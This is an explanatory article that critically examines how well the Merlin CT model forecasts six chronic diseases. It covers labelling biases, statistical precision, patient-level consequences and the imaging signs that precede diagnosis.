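The pattern suggests that missing codes are a bigger problem at Stanford than false ones, but it doesn't show that codes catch only a fifth of the diseases in Merlin's forecast. A slightly abnormal blood test during a hospital stay often needs no diagnosis. Chronic kidney disease also raises creatinine and has its own codes, so some patients with raised creatinine probably had a correct code that Guo and colleagues were not counting. A chronic disease also has many chances to be recorded over five years.

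Medical records also contain codes for diseases the patient doesn't have. Of the Stanford inpatient scans that Aali and colleagues examined, 28 had a code for fatty liver, but only 7 or 14 of those met the imaging criteria, depending on the cutoff. Of the scans where neither the radiologist's report nor a version of Merlin indicated fluid in the abdomen, 16.4% had a code for it. The reports and the software are sometimes wrong too, so not all of these codes are false. Some studies of medical records guard against stray codes by requiring two on different dates, but the rule that Blankemeier and colleagues describe requires only one.

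If coding errors were random, they would make Merlin look worse than it is. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80, but one in ten patients labeled healthy has the disease and looks just like a progressor on the scan. Merlin would rank a progressor above one of those patients only half the time, so the measured AUROC would fall to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Errors in the dates can have the opposite effect. A man who has had diabetes for ten years and gets all his care elsewhere might come to Stanford's emergency department with abdominal pain and have a CT scan. If Stanford first records his diabetes two days later, the rule counts him as a progressor, although his scan shows the effects of a decade of diabetes. Recognising those effects is much easier than forecasting a disease that has not started.

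Zambrano Chaves and colleagues partly protected against this by requiring at least one recorded visit in the year before the scan and excluding patients diagnosed at the time of the scan. Merlin's rule, as described, excludes people with an earlier code but sets no minimum length of record before the scan. A third of the patients in the dataset came through the emergency department, so new patients who already had a disease could make up a good part of those counted as developing it.

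### Who gets tested

Patients who are ill for other reasons see more doctors and have more tests, so the hospital is more likely to find a second disease. For example, two women might have equally mild kidney disease. One has a tumour and gets a blood test before every round of chemotherapy, and within a few months her record has a code for kidney disease. The other visits Stanford only twice in six years, about a sore knee. Nobody measures her creatinine, so she goes into the healthy class.

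A network could rank these two patients correctly without any information about their kidneys, because the tumour, or the surgery that removed it, is visible on the scan. Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Unlike random label errors, it can raise the AUROC, because its label errors are related to what the scan shows.

We don't know how much this affects Merlin. It should matter most for diseases that doctors find only by testing, such as chronic kidney disease, diabetes and osteoporosis, and less for heart attacks. One could check by comparing only patients who had similar numbers of visits and tests after their scans. If Merlin still ranked those who developed the disease higher, detection bias would be unlikely to explain the result.

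### Unequal follow-up

To be included, a patient who stays healthy needs five years of records, while a patient who develops the disease needs records only until the first diagnosis code. Ben and Dev had equally short records, but the rule kept only Ben because he developed the disease.

The share of progressors comes out too high because patients who leave Stanford undiagnosed within five years are excluded, while those diagnosed before leaving are counted. Suppose 1,000 patients have no diagnosis at the scan, and 100 of them will develop the disease within five years. Now suppose 800 leave Stanford at random times during those five years. The 200 who stay include 20 progressors and 180 healthy patients. Of the 80 future cases among those who leave, about half receive a diagnosis code before leaving, which adds 40 progressors. The usable data then contain 60 progressors and 180 healthy patients,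 so the apparent risk is 25% instead of 10%. For the same reason, the shares of 11% to 22% in the Stanford data are not estimates of how often these diseases develop.

The definition also affects the ranking, because death ends a patient's record. Everyone in the healthy class was alive five years after the scan, but a progressor could have died soon after the diagnosis. A patient with advanced cancer who died after two years is therefore in the data only if a code for a disease such as kidney disease was recorded first. As a result, severe illness of any kind, which is often easy to recognise on an abdominal scan, becomes a clue that the patient is a progressor.

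Reps and colleagues tested this kind of rule. They used the records of 86,360 Americans treated for depression to build models that predict nausea within three years. More than half of the patients had incomplete records, so the team first simulated the missing outcomes so that everyone's outcome was known. They set aside a quarter of the patients for testing. Among the rest, they cut records short, either at random or starting with the sickest patients, and trained models under different rules.

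The choice of rule made little difference to the ranking when patients left at random. The table shows the results when the sickest patients left. The "unequal rule" is the one used for Merlin. The alternative keeps everyone and counts patients who left without a diagnosis as not having the outcome.

| Patients with shortened records | Unequal rule, AUROC on its own training data | Unequal rule, AUROC on complete test data | Keeping everyone, AUROC on complete test data |
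|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| 50% | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.677 |
| 90% | 0.916 | 0.590 | 0.684 |

As more of the sickest patients left, the model trained under the unequal rule seemed to improve on its own data while getting worse at the real task. Reps and colleagues explain that such a model predicts a mixture of getting the disease and dropping out of the records, and they advise against the rule. Merlin's test patients were selected under the same rule, and Reps and colleagues warn that testing a model on such patients can also make its results look too good.

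The simulation was a deliberate worst case, and its models used past diagnoses and prescriptions instead of images, so the size of the drop can't be applied to Merlin. But the team also tested 21 prediction problems with real outcomes. The choice of rule mattered little over one year, but the unequal rule consistently did worse over three years. Merlin's window is five years, and many of its patients were seriously ill.

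A time-to-event model can use short records, but it would not remove the problem completely because it assumes that patients who leave have the same risk as similar patients who stay. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting studies like this one, calls it "informative censoring" when that assumption fails. It gives the example of HIV treatment programmes that did not actively trace their patients. The patients who dropped out had been sicker at the start, with a median of 64 CD4 immune cells per microlitre of blood, compared with 123 for those who stayed.

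A scan from October 2018 can be in the healthy class only if the patient's records continue to October 2023. If the team extracted the records earlier than that, the progressor class could include the most recent scans but the healthy class could not. Any change in scanners or scanning methods over the years when the scans were taken would then help the network tell the classes apart.

Reps and colleagues recommend testing a model twice, once with all the patients whose records stop early and once with none of them. For Merlin, the first test would add back patients like Dev and count them as not having the disease. The second would drop progressors like Ben and compare only people with five full years of records. If the AUROC stayed near 0.757 in both tests, unequal follow-up would be a minor concern.

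## How accurate was the forecast for each disease?

Merlin scored highest for osteoporosis (AUROC 0.80) and lowest for diabetes (0.72). The table gives the scores that Blankemeier and colleagues published, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It also includes the ImageNet baseline and the same type of network with random starting weights ("from scratch").

| Disease | Merlin | ImageNet baseline | From scratch |
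|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) | 0.60 (0.55–0.66) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) | 0.63 (0.58–0.67) |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.76 (0.72–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Hypertension | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) | 0.57 (0.54–0.61) |
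| Diabetes | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
| Average | 0.757 (0.743–0.772) | 0.71 (0.70–0.73) | 0.64 (0.62–0.66) |

Blankemeier and colleagues reported these same scores in their 2024 preprint. The number of training examples does not explain the order of the scores. Osteoporosis had the highest score but the fewest patients in the training set who went on to develop the disease (68), while atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease had the most (136) and the second-lowest score.

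### Merlin against the simpler networks

Merlin did much better than the network trained from scratch on five of the six diseases. The gap ranged from 0.10 for hypertension to 0.20 for osteoporosis, and for all five, Merlin's interval lies entirely above the other network's.

The ImageNet baseline came closer to Merlin, which beat it on the same five diseases by 0.03 (kidney disease) to 0.08 (ischemic heart disease). The two models' intervals are clearly separate only for the average. They just touch for ischemic heart disease and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, and they overlap for kidney disease, hypertension and osteoporosis.

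Overlapping confidence intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, especially when both ranked the same patients. If those patients are easy to rank, both scores go up, so the gap between the models varies less than it would if each were tested on different patients. A better check is to resample the patients many times and recalculate the gap each time. The study reports p-values for several of its other tasks but none for the forecast.

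Diabetes is the exception, because Merlin's pretraining brought no measured gain. Both comparison networks scored 0.74 and Merlin scored 0.72, a difference too small to show that pretraining did harm. A Swin Transformer trained from scratch, which was barely better than guessing for ischemic heart disease (0.52), reached 0.73 for diabetes. With a tenth of the labels, including only nine patients who developed diabetes, it reached 0.70.

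The features that distinguish future diabetes patients from the rest must therefore be easy to learn from a few hundred scans. Body fat is a plausible candidate because it takes up a large part of the image and a network can measure it without fine detail. The model could also be using something unrelated to the patient's body, such as the amount of blank padding around a short scan. The study doesn't test either explanation. One could do so by predicting diabetes from only fat volume and scan length, then comparing the result with 0.74.

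Osteoporosis shows the opposite pattern, with a large gain from each stage of training. The radiology reports also seem to have mattered most for this disease. A version of the network pretrained on diagnosis codes without reports scored only 0.68 (0.64–0.73) on osteoporosis, but came within 0.02 of Merlin on the other five diseases. Osteoporosis accounts for about 70% of Merlin's average lead over that version. Without it, Merlin would average 0.75 and the other version 0.74. The reports may have helped because radiologists mention thin bones and collapsed vertebrae even when nobody has entered a code for osteoporosis. But the evidence that reports are better than codes for forecasting is weaker than the averages suggest, because most of the lead comes from one disease with perhaps 23 progressors in the test set.

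### Training with a tenth of the labels

The next table gives the scores for each disease when the networks had only a tenth of the training labels. The last column shows the ImageNet baseline with all the training labels, for comparison.

| Disease | Progressors in the small training set | Merlin, a tenth of the labels | ImageNet baseline, a tenth of the labels | ImageNet baseline, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
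| Osteoporosis | 10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 14 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 9 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Hypertension | 11 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 20 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 9 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.708 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Merlin's score fell most for osteoporosis, from 0.80 to 0.69, and barely fell for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. It was still slightly higher than the ImageNet baseline's for every disease except diabetes, but the published intervals overlap for all six diseases.

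Blankemeier and colleagues claim that Merlin needs only a tenth as many labels as the baseline, which holds for the averages but for only some of the individual diseases. With a tenth of the labels, Merlin matched the fully trained baseline on kidney disease and beat it on the two heart and artery diseases, but scored 0.02 lower on hypertension, 0.04 lower on diabetes and 0.05 lower on osteoporosis.

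The factor of ten is also very rough. The baseline's score drops by only 0.03 when it is trained on a tenth of the labels, so a small error in Merlin's score changes the factor a lot. If the baseline improved by the same amount each time its labels doubled, it would need about 2.5 times as many labels as Merlin to reach 0.692, the bottom of Merlin's published interval, and about 27 times as many to reach 0.723, the top. The factor also depends on which few progressors happened to be in the small training set.

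A smaller training set would reduce only the number of training labels a hospital needs. The study also set aside a fifth of the usable scans for choosing settings and a fifth for testing. For kidney disease, these two sets include about 60 patients who developed the disease, in addition to the 14 in the small training set. A hospital that wants to know whether its own version works would need to follow up patients for these two sets too.

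### How precise are the scores?

The published intervals for osteoporosis and the other five diseases are much narrower than the estimated sizes of their test sets would allow. The training counts behind those estimates are also in some doubt. For kidney disease, the counts are 90 and 513. The study's figure labels them "Num Positives/Total", which would mean 423 healthy scans out of 513, but the methods section describes them as positive and negative examples, which would mean 513 healthy scans out of 603.

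The smaller training sets are slight evidence that the second number counts healthy scans rather than all scans. If it does, the small sets contain 347 of the 3,494 labels across the six diseases, or 9.9%, very close to the intended tenth. If it counts all scans, they contain 274 of 2,940, or 9.3%. The estimates below assume it counts healthy scans, but the choice makes almost no difference to them.

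A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1\,n_0}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, $n_1$ is the number of progressors and $n_0$ is the number of healthy patients. $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random progressors both score above the same healthy patient, and $Q_2$ estimates the chance that one progressor scores above two healthy patients. The formula includes these terms because the pairs are not independent. For example, one progressor with a very low score puts many pairs in the wrong order.

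For osteoporosis, A is 0.80, and the estimated test set has 23 progressors and 176 healthy patients. $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 0.59 and 12.44, which add up to 13.19. Dividing by 23 × 176 = 4,048 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.057. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11, on either side of A.

Nearly all of that comes from the third term, which depends on the number of progressors, so doubling the number of healthy patients would leave the margin at ±0.11. The table shows the margin calculated this way for each disease, alongside half the width of the published interval.

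| Disease | Progressors in the test set (estimate) | Margin from the formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 23 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 30 | ±0.10 | ±0.035 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 23 | ±0.12 | ±0.035 |
| Hypertension | 37 | ±0.10 | ±0.035 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 45 | ±0.09 | ±0.03 |
| Diabetes | 27 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 |

The published margins are about a third of the expected size for all six diseases. The formula makes assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but these are unlikely to cause a threefold error. Repeated scans of the same patient would make the true margins even wider, because two scans of one person provide less information than one scan from each of two people.

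We don't know the reason for the mismatch. The published margins are close to what the formula gives for a 50% interval, which would cover only the middle half of the resampled scores. That may be a coincidence, and Blankemeier and colleagues describe the margins as 95% intervals.

The hypertension result for the Swin Transformer, one of the weaker networks, is another hint that the intervals are too narrow. Trained on a tenth of the labels, the network scored 0.43, with a published interval of 0.39 to 0.48. That would mean it was reliably worse than guessing, which scores 0.5. The formula gives a wider interval of about 0.33 to 0.53, so the network may have learned nothing. It could also have been worse than guessing, because a network trained on 11 progressors may pick up a pattern that is reversed in other patients.

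The average is more precise than the individual scores because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors for the six diseases were independent, the formula's margins would combine to about ±0.04 for the average, compared with the published ±0.015. The true margin is probably wider than ±0.04, because many of the same patients appear in the tests for several diseases. The plausible range for Merlin's average is therefore at least as wide as 0.71 to 0.80.

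With these wider margins, Merlin is still clearly better than guessing for every disease. Even for diabetes, the lower end of the interval is about 0.61. For osteoporosis and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, Merlin is also clearly better than the network trained from scratch.

Merlin's lead over the ImageNet baseline is less certain. Suppose the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, since both ranked the same patients. Merlin's largest lead, 0.08 for ischemic heart disease, would then have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Its average lead of 0.04 to 0.05 is about the same size as the margin of error for that average. Merlin's pretraining probably helps, since it did better on five of the six diseases, but this test is too small to determine how much.

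We also can't tell which disease Merlin forecasts best. If it forecast all six equally well, chance alone would usually produce a spread at least as wide as the observed range of 0.72 to 0.80. Osteoporosis may well be easier to forecast than diabetes, but showing this would require several hundred patients who went on to develop each disease.

The team could resolve much of this without new scans by publishing how many patients in each test set developed the disease and how many stayed healthy, along with the models' scores for them. Anyone could then recalculate the intervals and test the difference between Merlin and the baseline directly.

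### Errors in public reports

A program that called every patient healthy would be correct for more than 80% of the usable scans, averaged over the six diseases. If Merlin really had the "75% accuracy" reported in NIH's research digest, it would be correct less often than that program.

The digest makes the same mistake with the current-visit diagnosis codes, reporting Merlin's average AUROC of 0.812 as "more than 81% accuracy". NIH's earlier press release correctly explains that, when given two scans, Merlin picked the one more likely to have a particular code over 81% of the time. In the trade press, Yee's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* correctly reported the forecast's average AUROC as 0.757, without converting it to a percentage.

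The press release overstated Merlin's lead over the ImageNet baseline. Out of 100 pairs of one patient who later developed the disease and one who stayed healthy, the baseline gives the healthy patient the higher risk in about 29 pairs, and Merlin does so in about 24.

Both NIH articles also suggest that Merlin detects features radiologists cannot see, though the press release says only that the findings "hint" at this, while the digest is more definite. The team did not test this idea when it evaluated the forecasts, because it compared Merlin with other networks, not with radiologists predicting diagnoses from the same scans. Radiologists don't normally make five-year forecasts from an abdominal CT scan, so nobody knows how well they would do.

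## What would this accuracy mean for a thousand patients?

A hospital using Merlin's forecast would have to choose a score above which it flags a patient for follow-up. It could not calculate from the average AUROC of 0.757 alone how many patients it would flag, or how many of the flags would be right, because those numbers also depend on the threshold and on how common the disease is.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

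Three percentages describe the results at a given threshold:

- sensitivity, the share of people who will get the diagnosis that the model flags;
- specificity, the share of people who will not get the diagnosis that the model leaves unflagged;
- positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who will get the diagnosis.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the scan. PPV starts from the flag, which is why Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call it more clinically relevant. The link between the three is

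$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi}{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and π is the incidence, the share of patients who will receive the diagnosis within five years. The top of the fraction is the share of patients flagged correctly, and the bottom adds the false alarms. A rarer disease produces fewer correct flags and more false alarms, so the PPV falls even though the model is the same.

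### From an AUROC to a count of patients

The Merlin study gives no sensitivity for the forecast at any threshold, so an estimate needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common choice is two normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance, one for patients who later get the diagnosis and one for those who do not. The AUROC, A, then fixes the distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations:

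$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad d=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.757)\approx 0.985$$

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two curves less than one standard deviation apart overlap a great deal.

A specificity of 80% requires a threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the average score of the patients who stay undiagnosed. That threshold is 0.14 standard deviations below the average score of the future cases, so about 56% of future cases score above it.

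Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients who don't yet have the disease will be diagnosed with it within five years. The model flags 84 of the 150 and misses 66. It also flags 20% of the other 850, which is 170 people, so about a third of its 254 flags are correct.

An incidence of 150 in 1,000 is close to the average share of progressors in Merlin's training data, but the labelling rule inflates that share. If only 50 in 1,000 patients will be diagnosed, Merlin flags 28 correctly and 190 incorrectly. The table also shows results for a stricter threshold with 95% specificity.

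| Future cases per 1,000 | Specificity | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 56% | 84 | 170 | 66 | 33% |
| 150 | 95% | 25% | 38 | 43 | 112 | 47% |
| 50 | 80% | 56% | 28 | 190 | 22 | 13% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% | 13 | 48 | 37 | 21% |

The stricter threshold removes three quarters of the false alarms but misses about three quarters of the future cases. A looser threshold that caught 90% of the 150 future cases would have to flag about 660 of the 1,000 patients, most of them false alarms.

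With 150 future cases and the 80% threshold, a flag raises a patient's risk from 15% to 33%. Not being flagged lowers it only to 9%, so it would be a mistake to tell unflagged patients that they are not at risk.

Merlin's results on diagnosis codes from the current visit show the effect of rarity in real data. The average AUROC was 0.812, but the average condition was present in only 3.1% of patients. Blankemeier and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.142, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. That is far better than the score of about 0.03 expected from guessing, but it means most flags for a typical condition would be wrong.

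### How far to trust these numbers

The counts depend on the assumed bell curves, especially at the strict threshold. If the future cases' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as the other patients' scores, with the AUROC still at 0.757, sensitivity would be 61% at the 80% threshold and 40% at the 95% threshold. If the other patients' scores were instead spread 1.5 times as widely as the future cases' scores, sensitivity would be 50% and 11%. So the strict threshold could catch from 17 to 60 of the 150 future cases, with the same AUROC and the same number of false alarms.

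Merlin's average AUROC is also uncertain because the test set is small. It could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.80, which would put sensitivity between 48% and 64% at 80% specificity. The ImageNet baseline's average AUROC was 0.71, so its sensitivity would also be 48%. If both measured averages are right, a model with Merlin's pretraining would find about 12 more of the 150 future cases than the baseline, with the same 170 false alarms.

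The figures above are for one disease, but Merlin forecasts six, and each forecast can produce false alarms. If each had 80% specificity and their errors were independent, a patient who will get none of the six diseases would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of at least one false flag. The true figure is probably lower, because the six scores come from one shared network and will tend to rise and fall together, but it is still more than 20%. A hospital that used all six forecasts would probably want stricter thresholds than one that used a single forecast.

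### Calibration

The counts so far depend only on how the scores rank patients. Telling a patient "your risk is 20%" also requires calibration, meaning that about 20 in 100 patients given that figure should go on to get the diagnosis.

Calibration affects how many people are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. The traditional treatment threshold of 20% would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 with QRISK2-2011 and nearly twice as many, 206, with NICE Framingham.

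Merlin's scores could easily be too high, because a network learns the case rate of its training data along with everything else. In the invented hospital where the labelling rule raised the apparent rate from 10% to 25%, a network trained on the records would predict an average risk of about 25%. If the case rate is the only thing that differs, the correction works on the odds, p/(1 − p):

$$\text{real odds}=\text{predicted odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}/(1-\pi_{\text{real}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

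Here the factor is (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.25/0.75), or one third. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, so the real odds are 1/3 and the real risk is 25%. A predicted risk of 25% corresponds to a real risk of 10%. The AUROC does not change, so checking it would not reveal the error.

The same thing happens when a model moves from a place where a disease is common to one where it is rarer, such as from a university hospital to a regional one. The formula would be only a first approximation for Merlin, because the patients with short records probably differed from the rest in health as well as in number.

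Overfitting causes a different error. A flexible model trained on few examples learns some of their random quirks, so its predictions for new patients tend to be too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk. Merlin could plausibly have this problem because its network is very large and it was fine-tuned on few positive examples.

A hospital can often correct calibration by using its own records to shift or stretch the predicted risks until they match its patients' outcomes. This cannot improve how the model ranks patients, and it takes more data than Merlin's test set contains. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Merlin's test set had perhaps 23 to 45 progressors per disease. One could still use that few to check whether the average predicted risk is about right and whether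 the predictions are too spread out.

### Net benefit

Even perfectly calibrated risks don't settle whether a model is worth using, because a false alarm and a missed case are rarely equally bad. Decision-curve analysis combines the two in one number, the net benefit:

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of patients. The threshold probability p_t is the lowest risk at which a doctor and patient would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%. The doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a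 correct flag. At a threshold of 20%, it counts one quarter as much.

The next table applies this to the 1,000 patients with 150 future cases, still assuming bell curves and also assuming perfect calibration. Net benefit is per 1,000 patients, calculated before rounding the counts. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so a useful model's net benefit has to be higher than both zero and the value in the last column.

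| Act if the risk is at least | Correct flags | False alarms | Net benefit of using Merlin | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 | 654 | 109 | 105 |
| 10% | 125 | 417 | 78 | 56 |
| 20% | 83 | 169 | 41 | −63 |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 5 | −700 |

The 20% row has almost the same threshold as the first example. Its net benefit of 41 means that using the model is worth as much as finding 41 future cases with no false alarms.

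A blood test for diabetes or kidney disease is cheap and safe, so a doctor might reasonably order one for a patient with a 10% risk. At that threshold, using Merlin is better than testing everyone or no one, even though most of the patients it flags won't develop the disease. If the test is harmless enough to justify at a 5% risk, Merlin adds little benefit over testing all 1,000 patients. It would help more if only 50 of the 1,000 were going to develop the disease. At the 5% threshold, testing everyone would then have a net benefit of zero, while using Merlin would have a net benefit of about 19.

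These figures somewhat overstate Merlin's usefulness, because a correct flag may refer to a diagnosis four years away and a blood test detects only disease that is already present. Some of the 125 correctly flagged patients would therefore have a normal blood test and need another later.

Starting treatment is harder to justify. Vickers and colleagues show how to derive the treatment threshold from a drug's benefits and harms. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Among 100 people with a 10% risk, it would prevent one heart attack and cause one serious side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the side effect occurred in 5% of people, the threshold would be 50%. Merlin would then select only 25 of the 1,000 patients, ten of them wrongly, and 135 of the 150 future cases would go untreated.

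Poor calibration can also do much more harm when doctors are deciding on treatment than when they are deciding on a blood test. Suppose Merlin overstated the odds threefold, as in the invented hospital. With the 50% threshold for treatment, doctors would treat 66 future cases and 108 other people. The net benefit would drop from 5 to −42, so the patients would be better off if nobody used the model. With the 10% threshold for a blood test, the same error would lower the net benefit from 78 to 66, which is still better than testing everyone.

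Not every drug needs a threshold as high as 50%, and doctors do prescribe some preventive drugs based on predicted risk. But for most of Merlin's six diseases, a doctor can easily check for the disease before treating it, using a blood pressure cuff, a blood or urine test, or a bone density scan. A doctor has little reason to start blood pressure tablets because of a CT score when measuring blood pressure takes a few minutes.

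### What the study reports

For the five-year forecast, Blankemeier and colleagues report the AUROC and its confidence interval, but no sensitivity, specificity, PPV, calibration or net benefit. For any medical prediction model, the 2024 guidance from Van Calster and colleagues recommends reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Of these, only the AUROC is available for the forecast. With the plot of predicted risks, this section could have used the real distributions instead of assuming bell curves.

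Under the guidance, calibration is less important when a model is tested on the same population it was trained on, as Merlin's forecast was, and a simpler check is acceptable. Machine learning studies in medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery.

Some studies do express their results as numbers of patients. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* tested whether a model could identify patients who should skip a heart CT scan and go straight to angiography, an X-ray exam done by threading a tube into the arteries. It reports net benefit and the consequences per 1,000 patients at risk thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The Stanford team could calculate the same figures from the scores it already has, but they would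 be rough because the test set has so few progressors.

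## What can a scan show before a diagnosis is made?

An abdominal CT scan can show hardened arteries, fat around the organs, wasted muscle, thin bone and shrunken kidneys, sometimes years before a doctor records a diagnosis. Researchers have measured most of these signs one at a time and linked them to later illness. Merlin could be using any of them to predict disease, but Blankemeier and colleagues did not test which ones it uses, or whether the patients it ranks as highest risk already had the disease when they were scanned.

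### The visible signs

The aorta, the body's largest artery, runs down the front of the spine, so every abdominal scan includes part of it. Fatty plaque in an artery wall often hardens with calcium as it ages, so calcium in the aorta is direct evidence of atherosclerosis. People with plaque in the aorta tend to have it in the coronary arteries too, which links aortic calcium to ischemic heart disease. Aortic calcium is also linked to hypertension, which damages artery walls, and to chronic kidney disease, which upsets the balance of calcium and phosphate in the blood.

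The usual measure is the Agatston score. Software finds each calcium deposit on each slice, multiplies its area by a weight for its density, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Agatston score}=\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the area of deposit i in square millimetres. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the deposit's peak density is 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399 and 4 for anything denser. A deposit of 10 mm² with a peak of 350 HU adds 30 to the score.

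This method suits scans without contrast dye. A minute after the dye is injected, the blood in the aorta can itself exceed 130 HU, and nearly all of Merlin's scans were taken at that point. Merlin has no fixed threshold and could learn that dense calcium is brighter than dyed blood, but faint deposits are harder to distinguish.

Abdominal fat lies either under the skin (subcutaneous fat) or deeper, around the organs (visceral fat). Visceral fat is more harmful and tends to accompany a poor response to insulin, high blood pressure and unhealthy blood lipids, so it is relevant to diabetes, hypertension and both of Merlin's heart and artery categories. Fat inside the liver is a related sign, especially for diabetes, and it lowers the liver's density. Without dye, a typical liver is near 58 HU and pure fat is near −100. If the two densities simply average, each percentage point of fat lowers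 the liver's density by about 1.6 HU, and a liver at 28 HU would be about a fifth fat. This calculation is unreliable for most of Merlin's scans because they use dye, which brightens the liver by an amount that varies from patient to patient.

Muscle takes up much of the sugar that enters the blood after a meal, so people with little muscle, or with a lot of fat in their muscles, have a higher risk of diabetes. Fat within a muscle lowers its density on CT. But weak muscle also accompanies kidney disease, heart failure, brittle bones and many illnesses outside Merlin's six, so it is a sign of poor health in general, as well as of age. *Deep learning reveals relationships between muscle and adipose tissue* (Chaudhari, 2026), a study of routine abdominal scans of 10,835 people, found the expected loss of 5–10% of muscle per decade and a rising ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat in older adults.

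Osteoporosis has the most direct sign. The inside of a vertebra is a mesh of fine struts called trabecular bone, which thins as the disease develops. Software can measure the average density of this bone in the first lumbar vertebra, L1. A scan may also show a collapsed vertebra, a fracture that can be enough for a diagnosis.

Adult kidneys are usually 10 to 12 cm long. Years of disease can shrink them, thin their outer layer and leave scars that make the outline uneven. A scan can also show cysts, stones or a blockage. However, early kidney disease often does not change the kidneys' size or outline, and diabetes can enlarge them at first. Small, scarred kidneys therefore mostly indicate well-established disease.

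### What happened to people with these signs

The best-known long-term evidence comes from adults without symptoms who had a CT scan to check for bowel cancer. Pickhardt, Graffy and colleagues (2020), in *Automated CT biomarkers for opportunistic prediction of future cardiovascular events and mortality*, ran five automated measurements on scans of 9,223 of these adults. Their mean age was 57, and they attended one US medical centre between 2004 and 2016. Over a median of 8.8 years, 1,831 of them had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, or died, with 549 deaths in total.

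The table compares people who died with people who did not. The AUROC is for death within five years. The hazard ratio is the death rate among the quarter of people with the worst measurements, divided by the rate among everyone else.

| CT biomarker | Median, died | Median, survived | AUROC | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic calcium (Agatston score) | 873 | 48 | 0.743 | 4.53 |
| Muscle density (HU) | 22 | 31 | 0.721 | 3.58 |
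| Visceral-to-subcutaneous fat ratio | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.661 | 2.28 |
| L1 vertebral density (HU) | 146 | 169 | 0.646 | 2.73 |
| Liver density (HU) | 56 | 58 | 0.619 | 1.82 |

Body mass index had an AUROC of 0.499, no better than guessing. Combining aortic calcium, muscle density and liver density raised the five-year AUROC to 0.782. The results for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure followed a similar pattern, with hazard ratios from 1.62 to 3.53.

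A hazard ratio of 4.53 implies that about 60% of the deaths were among the quarter of people with the most aortic calcium. But only 6% of the whole group died, so even in that quarter, roughly 86% of people were still alive when follow-up ended.

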